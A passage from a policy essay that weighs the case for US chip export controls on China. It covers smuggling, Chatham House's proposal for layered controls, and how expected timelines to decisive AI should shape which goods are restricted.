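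Feith counts Chinese complaints and smuggling as signs that the controls are working. Critics can point to an estimate he cites himself, that smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power. If both shortages and large-scale evasion count as success, it is hard to say what would count as failure. The lag between Chinese and American models is a better test of his argument, and it has stayed short.

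Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chip controls alone will largely fail, because growing demand makes smuggling profitable, developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and countries benefit from using AI widely as well as from building the best model. Chatham House would add limits on training, checks on who uses models through the cloud, and controls on what those users may ask for, because evading all of these would be harder than evading one.

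Supporters of chip controls can answer that American developers also benefit from better algorithms and can apply them to far more chips. In the formula above, faster progress shortens China's lag but doesn't eliminate it as long as the gap in computing power remains. The other layers also depend partly on hardware. A government can check cloud customers only if it knows where the large groups of chips are, and Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

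Graylin and Rosenwasser go further than Chatham House, because they think the denial of chips itself strengthened China's industry. Their OpenRouter figures show that Chinese models are popular, but many developers choose them because they are cheap, and the figures leave out purchases that large companies make directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The harder problem for supporters of the controls is that once Chinese developers have built their software around Huawei's chips, lifting the controls would not bring those customers back.

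### How long is long enough

The value of a temporary restriction depends on when AI becomes capable enough to give its owner a decisive economic or military advantage. The table shows how likely this is to happen while a restriction still works, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Even odds of decisive AI within | Restriction works for 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 75% | 94% |
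| 5 years | 24% | 43% | 67% |
| 15 years | 9% | 17% | 31% |

If decisive AI is probably two years away, a leaky restriction that works for four years may be enough. If it is 15 years away, the same restriction will probably have lapsed by then, and American companies will have lost sales while Chinese ones gained experience.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued in February for loosening the controls. It said strict controls make less sense if AI that far surpasses people at every mental task is not close, because they shut American suppliers out of a huge market and leave it to Chinese chips, which are improving. It concluded that such AI was not close, since progress seemed to have plateaued and leading models had become hard to tell apart.

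AI progress no longer looks like a plateau. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks models can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. That length, measured mostly on software tasks, had been about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours. The conditional argument still holds, because fast progress does not prove that superintelligence is near, but anyone using it now needs a reason other than a plateau to expect a long wait.

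A seven-month lead would matter more if AI systems took over AI research. Barnett points out that such systems could speed up progress just by running, without a larger training run. The country with seven times as many chips could then run seven times as many of these systems, and a lead that has stayed at a few months might start to grow.

Beijing has acted as if it has time. Graylin and Rosenwasser take its reluctance to import the H200 as evidence that China is not racing towards human-level AI at any cost, since a government in a hurry would be unlikely to refuse a better chip. Feith suggests that some Chinese buyers may have been waiting for Blackwell chips or already getting chips better than the H200 through smuggling and rental. That would explain why companies were in no rush to buy the H200, but not why customs officials turned it away.

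Expectations about timing also affect which goods to restrict. If decisive AI is likely by 2028, restricting chips and rented computing matters most, because denying China a lithography machine in 2026 would hardly change its chip output before then. If decisive AI is more likely in the late 2030s, chips sold in 2026 will be obsolete long before it arrives, while factories equipped in 2026 may still be producing. A government that expects a long wait therefore has less reason to restrict older chips and more reason to restrict lithography machines.
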